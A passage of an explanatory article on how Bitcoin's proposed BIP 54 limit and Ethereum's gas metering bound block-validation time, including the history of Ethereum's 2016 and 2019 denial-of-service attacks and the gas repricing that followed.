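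Even the 10-second block would be expensive to make, because the attacker would first have to fill 89 blocks with specially prepared coins and give up the fees those blocks could have earned. The delay is proportional to the preparation, so an attacker who prepared only one block would delay the same laptop by about 112 milliseconds. Poinsot compared this with Taproot coins, which need no preparation. Their slowest block takes about as long to check as an older-style block under the limit with six or seven blocks of preparation. If the old rules were tightened much further, attackers could therefore cause the same delay more cheaply with Taproot coins.

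### Coins that might depend on the old features

Corallo had already proposed the opposite approach in 2019, with a fix that would have disabled several rarely used features of older scripts. These included OP_CODESEPARATOR (which lets a signature cover only part of a script), unusual signature types, and unlocking data that does more than push items onto the stack.

Other developers objected that somebody's money might depend on one of these features. For example, a woman might sign a transaction in 2018 that becomes valid only in 2030, then destroy the key so that her heirs cannot spend the money early. If the transaction pays into a script that uses OP_CODESEPARATOR, and a soft fork disables the opcode before then, her heirs lose the money. Developers could exempt coins that already exist when the new rule starts, but that wouldn't help the heirs, since their coin will not exist until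 2030. Nobody can count these transactions, because people keep them private until they use them.

The features may be unused, and nobody in the dispute seems to have identified a real coin at risk. But a developer who disables them risks other people's money on the assumption that they are unused. The 2019 restrictions were also a weaker defence than they had seemed. In *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival*, a thread on a developers' forum, Poinsot describes building the slowest block and then realizing that it could be adapted to comply with the 2019 rules. The developers then reconsidered their options and settled on counting signature operations. Another rule could have reduced the worst case by a further factor of seven, but Poinsot judged that it was not worth the extra risk of confiscation.

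Antoine Riard, another Bitcoin developer, warned in the 2025 exchange that even a small risk of confiscation might keep the new limit from gaining wide support. Poinsot answered that the limit disables no opcode or other feature and makes no innocent transaction invalid. Riard then asked whether the limit would apply to coins locked before the soft fork. He thought that applying it to them would raise much the same concern as in 2019.

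The limit applies to old coins, since it covers every transaction in later blocks, but anybody who has the keys can spend the same coins in several smaller transactions. For one coin to exceed the limit alone, its scripts would need at least 126 multiple-signature checks, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for that. The remaining risk is to somebody who has already signed one transaction that spends a great many old-style coins and has since lost the keys, so they could not split it. Such a transaction would normally be too large to relay, so its owner must have been planning to ask a miner to include it in a block. That makes the risk much smaller than under the 2019 proposal, but not zero.

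Riard also wanted each of BIP 54's four fixes to have its own proposal, so that a disagreement about one would not hold up the rest. Poinsot preferred to bundle them because every soft fork takes a lot of work to deploy, whatever it contains.

Riard later questioned the counting method, because when several people build a transaction together, one of them could use up the allowance with a multiple-signature opcode that takes a single byte but counts as 20. Poinsot replied that BIP 54 reuses a counting method already in the consensus rules to avoid adding another. The limit therefore overcounts some opcodes, but it requires less new code on which nodes could disagree.

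### Slow blocks on a test network

To persuade people to adopt the limit, its supporters had to show that the problem was real without teaching anyone to exploit it. Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin engineer, worried that even a public test might give away too much. Poinsot (2026), in *BIP 54 active on Bitcoin Inquisition*, describes a compromise in which experts could see the details of the worst case in a semi-private forum thread, while everyone else could watch a block that was slow to check but far from the worst case.

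Poinsot and the developer Anthony Towns first did this in late March 2026 on Signet, one of Bitcoin's public test networks. Poinsot prepared six slow transactions, and Towns mined them in six consecutive blocks. Towns then replaced those blocks with a competing chain so nodes joining Signet later would not have to check them.

| Machine | Time to check one block |
|---|---|
| Modern hardware | 4 seconds |
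| Mid-range server | about 20 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small low-cost computer | over a minute |
| Cheap rented virtual server | about 5 minutes |

Nodes running Bitcoin Inquisition, a version of the software for testing proposed rules, already enforced BIP 54 and rejected all six blocks. Poinsot then divided the transactions into smaller ones that spent the same coins and were valid under BIP 54, and Towns mined those in six more blocks. This directly answered part of the confiscation objection, at least for owners who still have their keys.

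The developers repeated the demonstration three times on 8 and 9 April, at hours chosen to suit different time zones, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Demonstration of “Attack Blocks” On Bitcoin’s Signet Test Network*. This time the developer b10c measured the effect across the network, using a program that connected to about 190 Signet nodes and is described in b10c's *BIP-54* (2026). As soon as a node announced a new block, the program asked it for a transaction from that block. A node answers only after it has checked the block, so the delay minus the messages' travel time gives the checking time. For six blocks, b10c compared the results with the log of b10c's own node, and they differed by less than 2%.

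| Nodes finished | Ordinary block: time to check | Slow block: time to check | Slow block: time until the node announced it as checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 seconds | 8.2 seconds | 27.5 seconds |
| 50% | 0.18 seconds | 19.7 seconds | 31.7 seconds |
| 75% | 0.45 seconds | 32 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 90% | 0.74 seconds | 78.3 seconds | 114 seconds |

The last column gives the time since the first announcement that b10c's program received. For an ordinary block, half the nodes had announced the block after about 0.2 seconds and more than 90% after 0.6 seconds.

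Checking times for the slow blocks ranged from about 2.5 seconds to 5 minutes. In a log that b10c published, a node spent 81 seconds on one block, 79 of them checking the 401 inputs of a 999,557-byte transaction. F2Pool's transaction was the same size and had almost 14 times as many inputs, but nodes in 2015 checked it in about 25 seconds. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much work checking takes, and BIP 54 counts signature operations instead.

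The blocks also spread slowly, because the delays added up from one node to the next. Nodes normally forward a short summary of a new block before they finish checking it, leaving out transactions that their neighbours probably already have. No neighbour had the slow transaction, because nodes do not relay transactions of that kind. Each node had to request it from the node that forwarded the summary, which sent it only after finishing its own check.

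The median node took about 160 times as long as usual, but ordinary Signet blocks contain few transactions, so the slowdown would be smaller relative to a full block. The main Bitcoin network may also have a different mix of machines. But Poinsot deliberately chose blocks far from the worst case. The public demonstrations confirm that checking a block can take minutes on a weak machine. Most people have to trust the experts who have seen the details for the figure of more than an hour.

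### Where BIP 54 stands

BIP 54 is still a proposal in December 2026, and the old blocks remain valid on the main network. On 22 May, Poinsot (as darosior, 2026, *BIP 54*) changed its status to "Complete", the status OP_CAT's proposal also has. Towns was surprised that a consensus change could be complete without stating when and how it would take effect. A BIP editor replied that developers could add those details later.

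Bitcoin Core already uses this limit in its relay policy. Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork* lists a 2025 change that makes transactions with more than 2,500 of these operations non-standard. A miner can still put such a transaction directly into a block, as F2Pool did.

On 24 July 2026 Poinsot submitted code to Bitcoin Core that enforces BIP 54 as a consensus rule, but only on a private network that developers run on their own machines. Activating it on the main network would require a separate decision. The maintainer of another Bitcoin library compared that library with Poinsot's code on 39 published test cases and 27 new ones, including transactions with 2,500 and 2,501 operations, and the results matched in every case. Other reviewers introduced deliberate errors to see whether the tests would catch them. The tests missed some errors that started a rule one block early or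 late, so Poinsot strengthened them in November. By the middle of that month two reviewers had approved the revised code, but Bitcoin Core had not yet merged it.

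## How Ethereum gas stops any program

The slow Bitcoin transactions were possible because senders pay for block space, and the older rules do not count the bytes a node has to hash. An Ethereum node instead charges gas for each operation just before running it, and stops the program if the remaining gas doesn't cover the charge.

### One transaction from start to finish

The sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use, called the gas limit, and the highest price they will pay per unit. They pay in ether, Ethereum's currency, and usually quote prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether. Before running the transaction, a node checks that the sender's account has enough ether to pay for the whole gas limit at that price.

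*Gas and fees*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, describes a transaction with a limit of 50,000 gas. The transaction calls a contract that writes the number 42 to memory and then to an empty storage slot.

| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial charge, before any code runs | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Two PUSH1 opcodes put 42 and a memory address on the stack | 6 | 28,994 |
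| MSTORE writes 42 to memory | 6 | 28,988 |
| Two more PUSH1 opcodes put 42 and a slot number on the stack | 6 | 28,982 |
| SSTORE writes 42 to storage | 22,100 | 6,882 |
| STOP ends the program | 0 | 6,882 |

The initial charge covers work that every transaction requires, such as checking the signature and updating the sender's account. The transaction uses 43,118 gas in total, and the sender does not pay for the other 6,882. At 12 gwei per unit, the fee is 517,416 gwei, or about 0.0005 ether.

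If the sender had set a limit of 40,000, only 18,982 gas would have been left when the program reached SSTORE, too little to run it. The node would have undone everything the contract did, but the sender would still have paid for all 40,000. Nodes have already done the work when a transaction fails, and if failed transactions were free, anybody could keep the network busy with programs that always fail. A transaction with a limit below 21,000 is invalid, so it never enters a block and the sender pays nothing.

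A contract can also stop itself with the opcode REVERT, for instance when a buyer has not sent enough money. The node then undoes the contract's changes but returns the unused gas.

### What each operation costs

The gas schedule is part of the consensus rules, so every node deducts the same amounts. The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*, part of an executable specification, lists current charges.

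| Operation | Gas |
|---|---|
| Add or subtract | 3 |
| Multiply or divide | 5 |
| Hash some data | 30, plus 6 per 32 bytes |
| Read a storage slot | 2,100 the first time in a transaction, then 100 |
| Fill an empty storage slot | 22,100, or 20,000 if the transaction has already accessed it |
| Change a filled storage slot | 5,000, or 2,900 if the transaction has already accessed it |
| Call another contract | 2,600 the first time in a transaction, then 100 |
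| Send ether with the call | 9,000 more |

The first access to a storage slot or contract uses more gas because the node may have to fetch the data from disk. Filling an empty slot uses over 7,000 times as much gas as an addition.

An upgrade called Glamsterdam will soon raise the cost of accessing storage and count the gas for new data separately, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026). Sending ether to an account that does not exist yet will then cost more than 21,000 gas. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Test State Gas Pricing*, each byte of new data costs 1,530 gas, which the node takes first from a separate pool and then from the ordinary gas. If the two together cannot cover the charge, the transaction runs out of gas, as it does today. The upgrade is due to activate on the Hoodi test network on December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s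 Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), but developers have not yet set a date for the main network.

Memory has its own formula. Ethereum measures memory in words of 32 bytes, and a program that has used a words has paid a total of

3a + ⌊a² / 512⌋ gas

where the brackets mean "drop the fraction". One megabyte (1,048,576 bytes) is 32,768 words, so it costs

3 × 32,768 + 32,768² / 512 = 98,304 + 2,097,152 = 2,195,456 gas

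or about 2.2 million. A program pays for everything up to the highest address it has used, so writing a single byte at the far end of that megabyte costs just as much as filling it. When the program goes further, the node charges only the difference between the new total and the old one.

The squared term hardly affects programs that use little memory. A kilobyte costs 98 gas, of which the squared term contributes 2. But a second megabyte costs 6.4 million gas, nearly three times as much as the first. Cooper and Zhou (2025), in *EIP-7923*, explain that this pricing was a defence against denial of service, but call it out of date and propose a charge proportional to the memory used.

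The squared term is also easy to avoid. Each call to a contract starts with empty memory, so the formula starts again from zero. A program could spread a megabyte over ten calls, one inside another, for about 310,000 gas instead of 2.2 million. Because one transaction may use at most 16.8 million gas, the charge of 3 gas per word still limits its memory to about 171 megabytes, however the calls are arranged.

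### An endless loop in four bytes

The following program never finishes on its own:

`JUMPDEST PUSH1 0 JUMP`

JUMPDEST marks a place where a jump may land. PUSH1 0 puts the number 0 on the stack, and JUMP goes to that position in the program, which is the JUMPDEST. PUSH1 takes two bytes, including its number, and JUMPDEST and JUMP take one each. Each pass through the loop uses 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 gas.

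Since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, a transaction can use at most 16,777,216 (2<sup>24</sup>) gas. The initial charge of 21,000 leaves 16,756,216, which is enough for 1,396,351 turns of the loop with 4 gas left over. In the next turn, JUMPDEST and PUSH1 use those 4, so the node stops at JUMP. By then it has run about 4.2 million opcodes, which takes 0.04 seconds at 100 million opcodes a second.

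Metering avoids the halting problem because the node stops the loop when the gas runs out, without having to determine whether the loop is endless. The node would also stop a useful calculation that was one unit of gas short, so senders have to estimate their gas limits with some care.

*EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed the cap on transactions. An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the counterpart of Bitcoin's BIPs. The cap applies to the gas limit the sender sets, not the gas the program uses, so a node can reject an oversized transaction without running it. A block that contains an oversized transaction is invalid.

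Before the cap, a single transaction could use all the gas in a block. *Capping Transaction Gas* examined 252 million transactions from a six-month period and found that the cap would mostly have affected a few sophisticated users and applications. No user would have paid more than 0.27 ether extra over that period.

BIP 54 also makes people divide very large transactions, which greatly reduces the total hashing. But dividing an Ethereum transaction leaves the program's work about the same and adds 21,000 gas for each extra transaction. Ethereum's cap therefore does little to reduce the work in a full block. It mainly prevents any single transaction from holding up a node for long, which should make it easier to run several transactions at once on different processor cores.

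Each block has a separate limit on its total gas, which rose from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025 (The Block, *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*, 2025). *Gas and fees* still uses 60 million in its examples. A block can therefore hold three transactions of the maximum size, with room left for smaller ones.

Validators, who propose and approve Ethereum's blocks, can change this limit without a hard fork. Each new block can raise or lower it by up to 1/1024. Going from 45 million to 60 million takes at least 295 blocks, or about an hour, if every validator agrees.

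A higher block gas limit lets users run more computation in each block but raises the worst-case validation time. If no operation took more than 20 nanoseconds per unit of gas, a block of 60 million gas would take at most 1.2 seconds to validate. To choose a safe limit, validators need to know the longest time any operation can take per unit of gas.

### Gas for called contracts

When one contract calls another, it passes on some of its remaining gas and gets back whatever the other contract does not use. In Rosu's example, a contract receives 1,000 gas, uses 600 itself, and calls a second contract that uses 300, which leaves the first contract with 100.

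A contract cannot pass on everything. If it has g gas left after paying for the call itself, the most it can pass on is

g − ⌊g / 64⌋

or about 63/64 of the total. With 1,000,000 gas, it can pass on 984,375 and must keep 15,625. Suppose the called contract contains the four-byte loop. It uses up all 984,375, and the node undoes its changes, but the first contract continues with the gas it kept. It can then try something else or report the failure. However, 15,625 gas is not enough to fill an empty storage slot, and a contract that runs short at this point can get stuck.

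The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest, because the available gas shrinks by at least 1/64 at each level. Ethereum allows 1,024 levels, but a transaction could never get that far. Even if the calls themselves were free, 16,777,216 gas would shrink to

16,777,216 × (63/64)<sup>1024</sup> ≈ 1.7

Gas also cuts short Buterin's chain of 51 contracts, in which each contract calls the next twice. Each call uses at least 100 gas, so a single transaction can make fewer than 168,000 calls. Nobody has to notice the doubling beforehand or work out a maximum for each contract.

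When a call sends ether, the called contract receives 2,300 more gas than the caller passes on. Sending the ether uses 9,000 of the caller's gas, so the total still falls. If the extra gas were larger than the charge, two contracts could keep each other running by sending the same ether back and forth.

### Refunds

Resetting a storage slot to zero refunds 4,800 gas. The node keeps refunds in a separate counter and applies them only after the program ends, so a program cannot use them to keep running.

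The refund is also limited to a fifth of the gas used, a limit checked by the Ethereum Foundation's *test_sstore_refund_quotient_cap()*. Suppose a transaction only clears ten slots, each using 5,000 gas plus 6 for the pushes. With the initial charge, it uses 71,060 gas. Its refunds add up to 48,000, but the limit is a fifth of 71,060, or 14,212, so the sender pays for 56,848.

Refunds were meant to encourage developers to clear data they no longer needed. Buterin and Swende (2021), in *EIP-3529*, argued for cutting refunds because the benefits were much smaller than expected and people were exploiting them. A later Ethereum Improvement Proposal would abolish the refund for clearing storage.

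Refunds let a block contain more work than its gas limit allows. *Overclocking Blocks with Gas Refunds* gives the example of a transaction that uses 45 million gas, which was possible before the cap, and gets a fifth of it back. It counts as only 36 million towards the block's limit, although nodes have done all the work. At this rate, a block with a limit of 60 million could contain 75 million gas of work. EIP-7778 would keep the refund for senders but count gas towards the block's limit before subtracting the refund.

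### Why the gas must run out

Gas is a whole number that cannot go below zero. Every opcode costs at least 1 gas except STOP, RETURN and REVERT, which can be free but end the program. A program that starts with G gas and calls no other contracts can therefore run at most G opcodes before it halts or runs out of gas.

Calls between contracts make termination harder to prove, because several contracts then have gas at the same time. Genet, Jensen and Sauvage (2020) noticed in *Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts* that the software nodes run deducts the gas passed to a called contract from the caller's gas balance immediately, while the Yellow Paper left that balance unchanged until the called contract had finished.

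In one example, a contract with 18 gas passes 10 to another. The call itself uses 3, and the called contract uses 6 and returns the remaining 4.

| What happens | Software: caller + called | Yellow Paper: caller, called | List used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 18 | 18 | 21, 21, 21, 21 |
| The call begins | 5 + 10 = 15 | 18, 10 | 21, 13, 13, 13 |
| The called contract uses 2 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 18, 8 | 21, 11, 11, 11 |
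| It uses 4 more | 5 + 4 = 9 | 18, 4 | 21, 7, 7, 7 |
| It halts | 5 + 4 = 9 | 18, 4 | 21, 6, 6, 6 |
| The caller resumes | 9 | 9 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |

With the software's method, the total never rises. It stays the same only when a contract halts and returns control to its caller, and this cannot repeat forever without new calls, which cost gas.

With the Yellow Paper's method, the total jumps from 18 to 28 when the call begins, so Genet and colleagues needed another quantity that always falls. They used a list with one number for each level of nesting, starting with the outermost contract. The example allows four levels. A running contract counts as its gas plus 3, and one that has just halted counts as its gas plus 2. Unused levels repeat the number of the innermost contract. (If a contract fails, it counts as 1 and the unused levels as 0.)

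The first number that differs determines which of two lists is smaller, just as dates are compared by year, then month, then day. Each list in the table is smaller than the one above it. When the call begins, for instance, the first number stays at 21 but the second falls from 21 to 13. Fixed-length lists of whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever, so the program must end.

Genet and colleagues proved that contracts terminate under both methods in Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a proof. The proof needed 57 intermediate results for the Yellow Paper's method and 14 for the one Ethereum's software uses. Earlier tools for verifying contracts had assumed that contracts terminate, and one formal model of the virtual machine had guaranteed it with an artificial step counter instead of gas.

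The proof assumes that every operation except the three free ones costs at least 1 gas. For the Yellow Paper's method, it also assumes a limit on nesting, which keeps the length of the lists fixed. The proof doesn't depend on the prices beyond that minimum, so the result still holds if the gas schedule changes. For the same reason, it gives no limit on running time, since a program would still terminate if one of its opcodes cost 1 gas and took an hour.

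The model is also much simpler than the real machine. It tracks gas, code and the position in the program but not the data, and it lets a jump land anywhere in the contract. This makes the result more general, since the model includes every path a real program could take and many it could not. But Genet and colleagues did not formally prove that their model matches the more complete descriptions of the virtual machine. They also considered only one transaction at a time, whereas a contract can continue a job over any number of transactions, as long as somebody pays for each one.

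### What payment adds to a limit

Gas would stop programs even if it were free. The four-byte loop would still end after 1,396,351 turns, but its author could send it again in every later block. Validators would also need another way to choose which transactions to include when there were too many.

The gas schedule determines how much gas an operation uses, and it changes only when developers upgrade the protocol. The price of a unit of gas changes from block to block:

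fee = gas used × (base fee + tip)

A higher tip can get a transaction into a block sooner, but it does not buy any more computation. The tip goes to the validator who proposes the block, who would otherwise have little reason to include any transactions. The protocol sets the base fee and destroys the ether that people pay for it. The fee discourages waste, but as on Bitcoin, the other nodes receive none of it even though they also run the transactions.

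The base fee depends on how full the previous block was. The target is half of the block's gas limit, and

new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target))

A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by the same percentage. When many people want to use the network, the fee rises until some of them wait or give up.

A short attack is cheap, but a long one is very expensive because each full block raises the base fee for the next by 12.5%. At a base fee of 0.1 gwei, where the examples in *Gas and fees* start, running the loop up to the transaction cap costs only about 0.0017 ether plus the tip, and filling a block of 60 million gas costs 0.006 ether. Fifty full blocks in a row, which take ten minutes, would cost about 17 ether in base fees, and a hundred would cost about 6,300 ether.

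Everyone else has to pay the higher price too, so an attacker with enough money can still keep ordinary users out for a while. The attacker's gas fees match the burden on nodes only if the gas schedule charges enough for slow operations, and in 2016 attackers found several that were underpriced.

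## Attacks on wrongly priced operations, and what repricing cost

For a whole block of Ethereum transactions, the general limit on metered programs becomes

worst-case validation time ≤ block gas limit × highest ratio of real time to gas charged

A single underpriced operation therefore sets the limit for the whole network.

The gas schedule stays the same between upgrades, but the time an operation takes depends on a node's software, its disk and how much data it stores. A price can therefore become too low without anybody changing it. According to Perez and Livshits's *Broken Metre*, Ethereum's designers chose the original prices so that each unit of gas would take a node one microsecond. By 2016, attackers had found operations that took about 20 times as long per unit.

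### The attacks of autumn 2016

The attacks began in September 2016, during Ethereum's developer conference in Shanghai, according to the website ethos.dev. In one, somebody flooded the network with transactions that repeated the opcode EXTCODESIZE, which gives the length of another contract's code. To get that single number, a node has to find the contract on disk. The opcode cost 20 gas, and Perez and Livshits estimate that an attacker could run it 1,500 times for less than a cent.

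Each of these transactions took 20 to 80 seconds when replayed on a rented four-core server, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. None used much more than 4 million gas, so the slowest took roughly 20 microseconds or more per unit of gas. Nodes still agreed on the record, but they produced blocks less than half as often as usual. At the worst point, a new block took more than 30 seconds.

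Soon afterwards, attackers turned to SUICIDE, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT. This opcode deletes a contract and sends its remaining ether to another address. The opcode itself cost no gas, and if no account existed at that address, the node created one. Attackers used it to create about 19 million empty accounts, which filled the nodes' memory. Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, was affected most because it used memory less efficiently than the alternatives.

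The security firm Least Authority had discussed gas pricing in an audit in early 2015, before the network opened, so the attacks should not have been a complete surprise.

On 13 October 2016, Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, asked miners to temporarily lower the block gas limit to 500,000. Miners could do this immediately, without a hard fork, but it restricted all users. Such a block could hold only 23 simple payments of 21,000 gas each, and it could still hold up to 25,000 EXTCODESIZE lookups at the old price.

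The lasting fix was EIP-150, a hard fork that took effect five days later at block 2,463,000 and raised the prices of operations that read from disk. The table combines prices from Perez and Livshits with prices from *Ethereum State Problems* (2021) by ChainSecurity, a firm that audits contracts. The last two columns divide 4 million gas by each price, ignoring the other instructions a program would need.

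| Operation | Old price | New price | Most in 4 million gas, before | Most in 4 million gas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE (length of a contract's code) | 20 | 700 | 200,000 | 5,714 |
| CALL (call another contract) | 40 | 700 | 100,000 | 5,714 |
| SLOAD (read a storage slot) | 50 | 200 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| SUICIDE (delete a contract) | 0 | 5,000 | no limit from its own price | 800 |

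If 200,000 lookups take 80 seconds, 5,714 take about 2.3 seconds. The new price achieved this without reducing the room for ordinary payments. SUICIDE also incurred an extra charge whenever it created an account.

### A clean-up that split the network

The new prices stopped attackers from cheaply creating more empty accounts, but nodes still had to store the existing ones. A second hard fork, Spurious Dragon, followed on 22 November. It made nodes delete an empty account whenever a transaction touched it, and people began sending transactions to remove the accounts.

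They had cleared about 4 million accounts by 24 November, when the network split at block 2,686,351. A transaction had touched an empty account and then run out of gas. When that happens, nodes are supposed to undo the transaction's changes, which here meant restoring the account. Geth left the account deleted, so its record no longer matched that of Parity, another program for running a node.

The developers fixed Geth and returned the network to one chain. Parity also had a bug, which according to ethos.dev would have split the network about 11,000 blocks earlier if Geth had been free of errors. Geth had to add a special case for Parity's bug. The clean-up had briefly split the network into two chains, while the EXTCODESIZE attack had only slowed it down.

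### Searching for slow programs

Perez and Livshits, who presented their work at a security conference in 2020, looked systematically for wrongly priced operations. They began by replaying about ten weeks of transactions from 2018 to time ordinary programs. The last column of this table shows their average times divided by the gas charged.

| Operation | Gas | Average time | Time per unit of gas |
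|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 3 | 82 nanoseconds | 27 nanoseconds |
| MUL | 5 | 97 nanoseconds | 19 nanoseconds |
| DIV | 5 | 476 nanoseconds | 95 nanoseconds |
| EXP (raise to a power) | about 51 | 288 nanoseconds | 6 nanoseconds |

Division took about 17 times as long per unit of gas as raising to a power. Even so, a block filled with divisions up to the limit at the time, 10 million gas, would have run in less than a second. The dangerous operations were disk reads. Their speed also depended on whether the data was already cached, which could change a program's running time tenfold.

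Perez and Livshits also measured how closely gas tracked the resources that transactions used. The correlation with storage rose from 0.78 before EIP-150 to 0.91 after it, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with memory rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and the correlation with processor time stayed near 0.5. They summarize the results for processor time and memory as "very little correlation", which seems too strong for the later memory figure. Even a near-perfect correlation among ordinary transactions would not protect the network from someone who deliberately writes a transaction that uses far more resources than its gas reflects.

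They searched for such exceptions with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate programs, keeps those that score best, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. Programs scored higher the less gas they used per second. The programs also had to be well formed, since one that took an item from an empty stack would fail immediately and take up little computing time.

After one generation, the search had found contracts that used 1.25 million gas per second, so a full block of them would take 8 seconds. The slowest came in generation 243, when a block using 9.9 million gas took about 93 seconds, or 9.4 microseconds per unit of gas. On average, the generated contracts ran more than 100 times slower than typical ones. All the major Ethereum clients were vulnerable, and nodes on ordinary hardware would have fallen behind the network. The Ethereum Foundation paid a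 $5,000 bounty for the discovery.

The 93-second result overstates how reliably the generated contracts could be used in an attack. When ChainSecurity tried to reproduce the results, some contracts that were slow in one block were fast in another, depending on the cache and the block's position in the chain. Its researchers therefore looked for a program that would be slow regardless of these conditions, and found one without using a genetic algorithm.

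### Looking up accounts that do not exist

Ethereum stores its accounts in a tree. To find one, a node follows branches from the root, which by 2021 took eight or nine steps. Each step is a database lookup and may require several disk reads. The tree arranges accounts by hash, so their positions are effectively random and a node can seldom reuse what it has just read. As people add accounts, the tree becomes denser and lookups take longer, but the gas charge stays the same.

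The attack was a loop of a few instructions. It used the amount of gas left as an address, looked up that address, discarded the result and repeated. Each pass used some gas, so the next pass looked up a different address, and almost none of these addresses had an account.

Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, working with Perez, reported the attack to the Ethereum Foundation on 4 October 2019. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) gives the timings for a run with 10 million gas.

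| Opcode used for the lookup | Price | Parity | Geth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODEHASH | 400 gas | about 90 seconds | about 70 seconds |
| EXTCODESIZE | 700 gas | about 50 seconds | about 38 seconds |

The other instructions in the loop use 16 gas per turn, so 10 million gas covers about 24,000 lookups at the lower price and 14,000 at the higher one. At either price, a lookup took Parity a little under 4 milliseconds and Geth a little under 3. The higher price therefore shortened the attack only because the same gas covered fewer lookups. In 2016, raising the price of EXTCODESIZE to 700 gas had seemed ample, but three years later an attack at that price could still cause a delay of 38 to 50 seconds.

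### Contracts that stopped working when reading cost more

Developers had already prepared another price rise, EIP-1884, for December 2019. Swende had measured opcodes that March and found that nodes were spending more and more time on storage reads. EIP-1884 raised SLOAD from 200 to 800 gas, and both BALANCE and EXTCODEHASH from 400 to 700. According to ChainSecurity, the attack could still take more than 30 seconds after the change.

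This rise broke contracts that had worked before. Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum contracts, has two commands for paying ether, `transfer` and `send`. Both give the receiving contract 2,300 gas to run its fallback function, the code that responds to the payment. After the rise, a fallback function that its author had checked against this limit could exceed it, even though the code had not changed.

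Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* gives the example of the contract for the NEXXO token sale. Its fallback function reads three storage slots, which hold the start date, the end date and whether the sale has stopped. These reads used to cost 600 gas in total. At 800 gas each, they cost 2,400, so the payment fails before the contract does anything else.

Dedaub examined all the contracts on the network, more than 20 million, with software that works out a program's gas use without running it. For each fallback function, the software found the path through the code that used the least gas at the old prices and at the new ones. It flagged a contract if that path used to fit within 2,300 gas and no longer would. Over 800 contracts were highly likely to fail. A broader search for contracts with at least one path that might fail found 7,000, many of them false alarms.

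Eight hundred contracts is a tiny share of 20 million, but the count doesn't measure how much money or activity depended on them. Some of the failures were avoidable, since someone buying into the NEXXO sale could send more gas with the payment. A contract that pays with `transfer` can't send more, because its author has already fixed the amount in the code. One contract by Aragon, a company that makes software for running organizations, could exceed the allowance by as little as 8 gas.

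Dedaub recommended reducing the gas charged for opcodes that write log entries, since fallback functions often use them. Halving the charge would have roughly halved the number of flagged contracts.

Raising the gas cost of reads also made a different attack easier. Some contracts keep a list that anyone can add to, and read the whole list each time they are used. If an attacker makes the list long enough, reading it takes more gas than a block allows and the contract becomes unusable. With 10 million gas, a program could read up to 50,000 slots at the old price and 12,500 at the new one. The same upgrade also lowered the gas cost of writes, and Dedaub estimated that the two changes together made this attack about seven times cheaper. Dedaub listed about 15,000 contracts that might be susceptible.

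OpenZeppelin (2026), another firm that audits contracts, points out that Fusaka's cap on gas per transaction adds to the problem. At today's price of 2,100 gas for a first read, one transaction can read fewer than 8,000 different storage slots.

Lowering an operation's price can also be dangerous. In January 2019, ChainSecurity found that an upcoming upgrade would make some storage writes cheap enough for a contract to perform with an allowance of 2,300 gas. Developers had relied on that allowance being too small for reentrancy, in which a contract calls back into another that has not finished updating its records. The upgrade would have exposed contracts that were safe under the old prices.

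### A penalty attackers could avoid

By the end of 2019, the developers knew about the lookup attack but had few options for responding to it. People were unhappy about the contracts EIP-1884 had broken, and users and miners wanted a higher block gas limit.

The first proposal, EIP-2583 of February 2020, would have added a penalty for lookups that found nothing and left ordinary lookups unchanged. Péter Szilágyi, a Geth developer, found a way around it. A node has to do the lookup before it can charge the penalty, so an attacker could put the lookup inside a separate call with enough gas for the lookup but too little for the penalty. The node would do the slow lookup, then cancel the inner call because it lacked the gas for the penalty. The outer program would still have its gas and could make another call. Raising the penalty above about 800 gas would therefore have had no further effect,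 so the developers abandoned the proposal.

Alexey Akhunov suggested adding a second budget, called oil. Contracts would not see how much oil they had left, so they could not come to depend on the amount. Running out, even in an inner call, would cancel the whole transaction. Swende drafted a similar scheme called karma.

The developers eventually chose a simpler proposal from Buterin, which raised the prices but kept a list of what each transaction had already accessed. The resulting EIP-2929 introduced the rule, still in today's gas schedule, that a transaction pays more gas the first time it accesses something than it does later. Ordinary programs tend to return to the same few places, so the increase affected them less than it affected the attack, which never accessed the same address twice. Total gas use rose by less than one percent, according to Swende and Szilagyi. A companion change,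 EIP-2930, kept existing contracts working by letting senders declare in advance what a transaction would access. Both took effect in the Berlin upgrade on 15 April 2021.

The Geth team also made lookups faster by adding a "snapshot", a second copy of the accounts and storage in a flat list, where a node can find an entry directly instead of following branches. The copy took up another 25 gigabytes of disk. The snapshot didn't change any consensus rule, so each node's owner could start using it without waiting for the others.

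Swende and Szilagyi give rough timings for an attack with 25 million gas.

| | No snapshot | With snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Before Berlin | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| After Berlin | about 3.1 seconds | about 0.3 seconds |

Together, the repricing and the snapshot made the attack nearly 50 times shorter. The snapshot shortened it more than the repricing did, but only on nodes that had a snapshot. On the main network, where blocks then held 15 million gas, an attack could still take 2.5 to 3 seconds on a Geth node without one. Gas refunds could double that time, and the more elastic block sizes planned for later in 2021 could double it again. A full block would have cost the attacker about 1.5 ether.

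The Foundation published the details on 18 May 2021, more than 19 months after receiving the report. Swende and Szilagyi write that the vulnerability was an "open secret" by then, because somebody had accidentally revealed it in public at least once.

### Work that no fee covers

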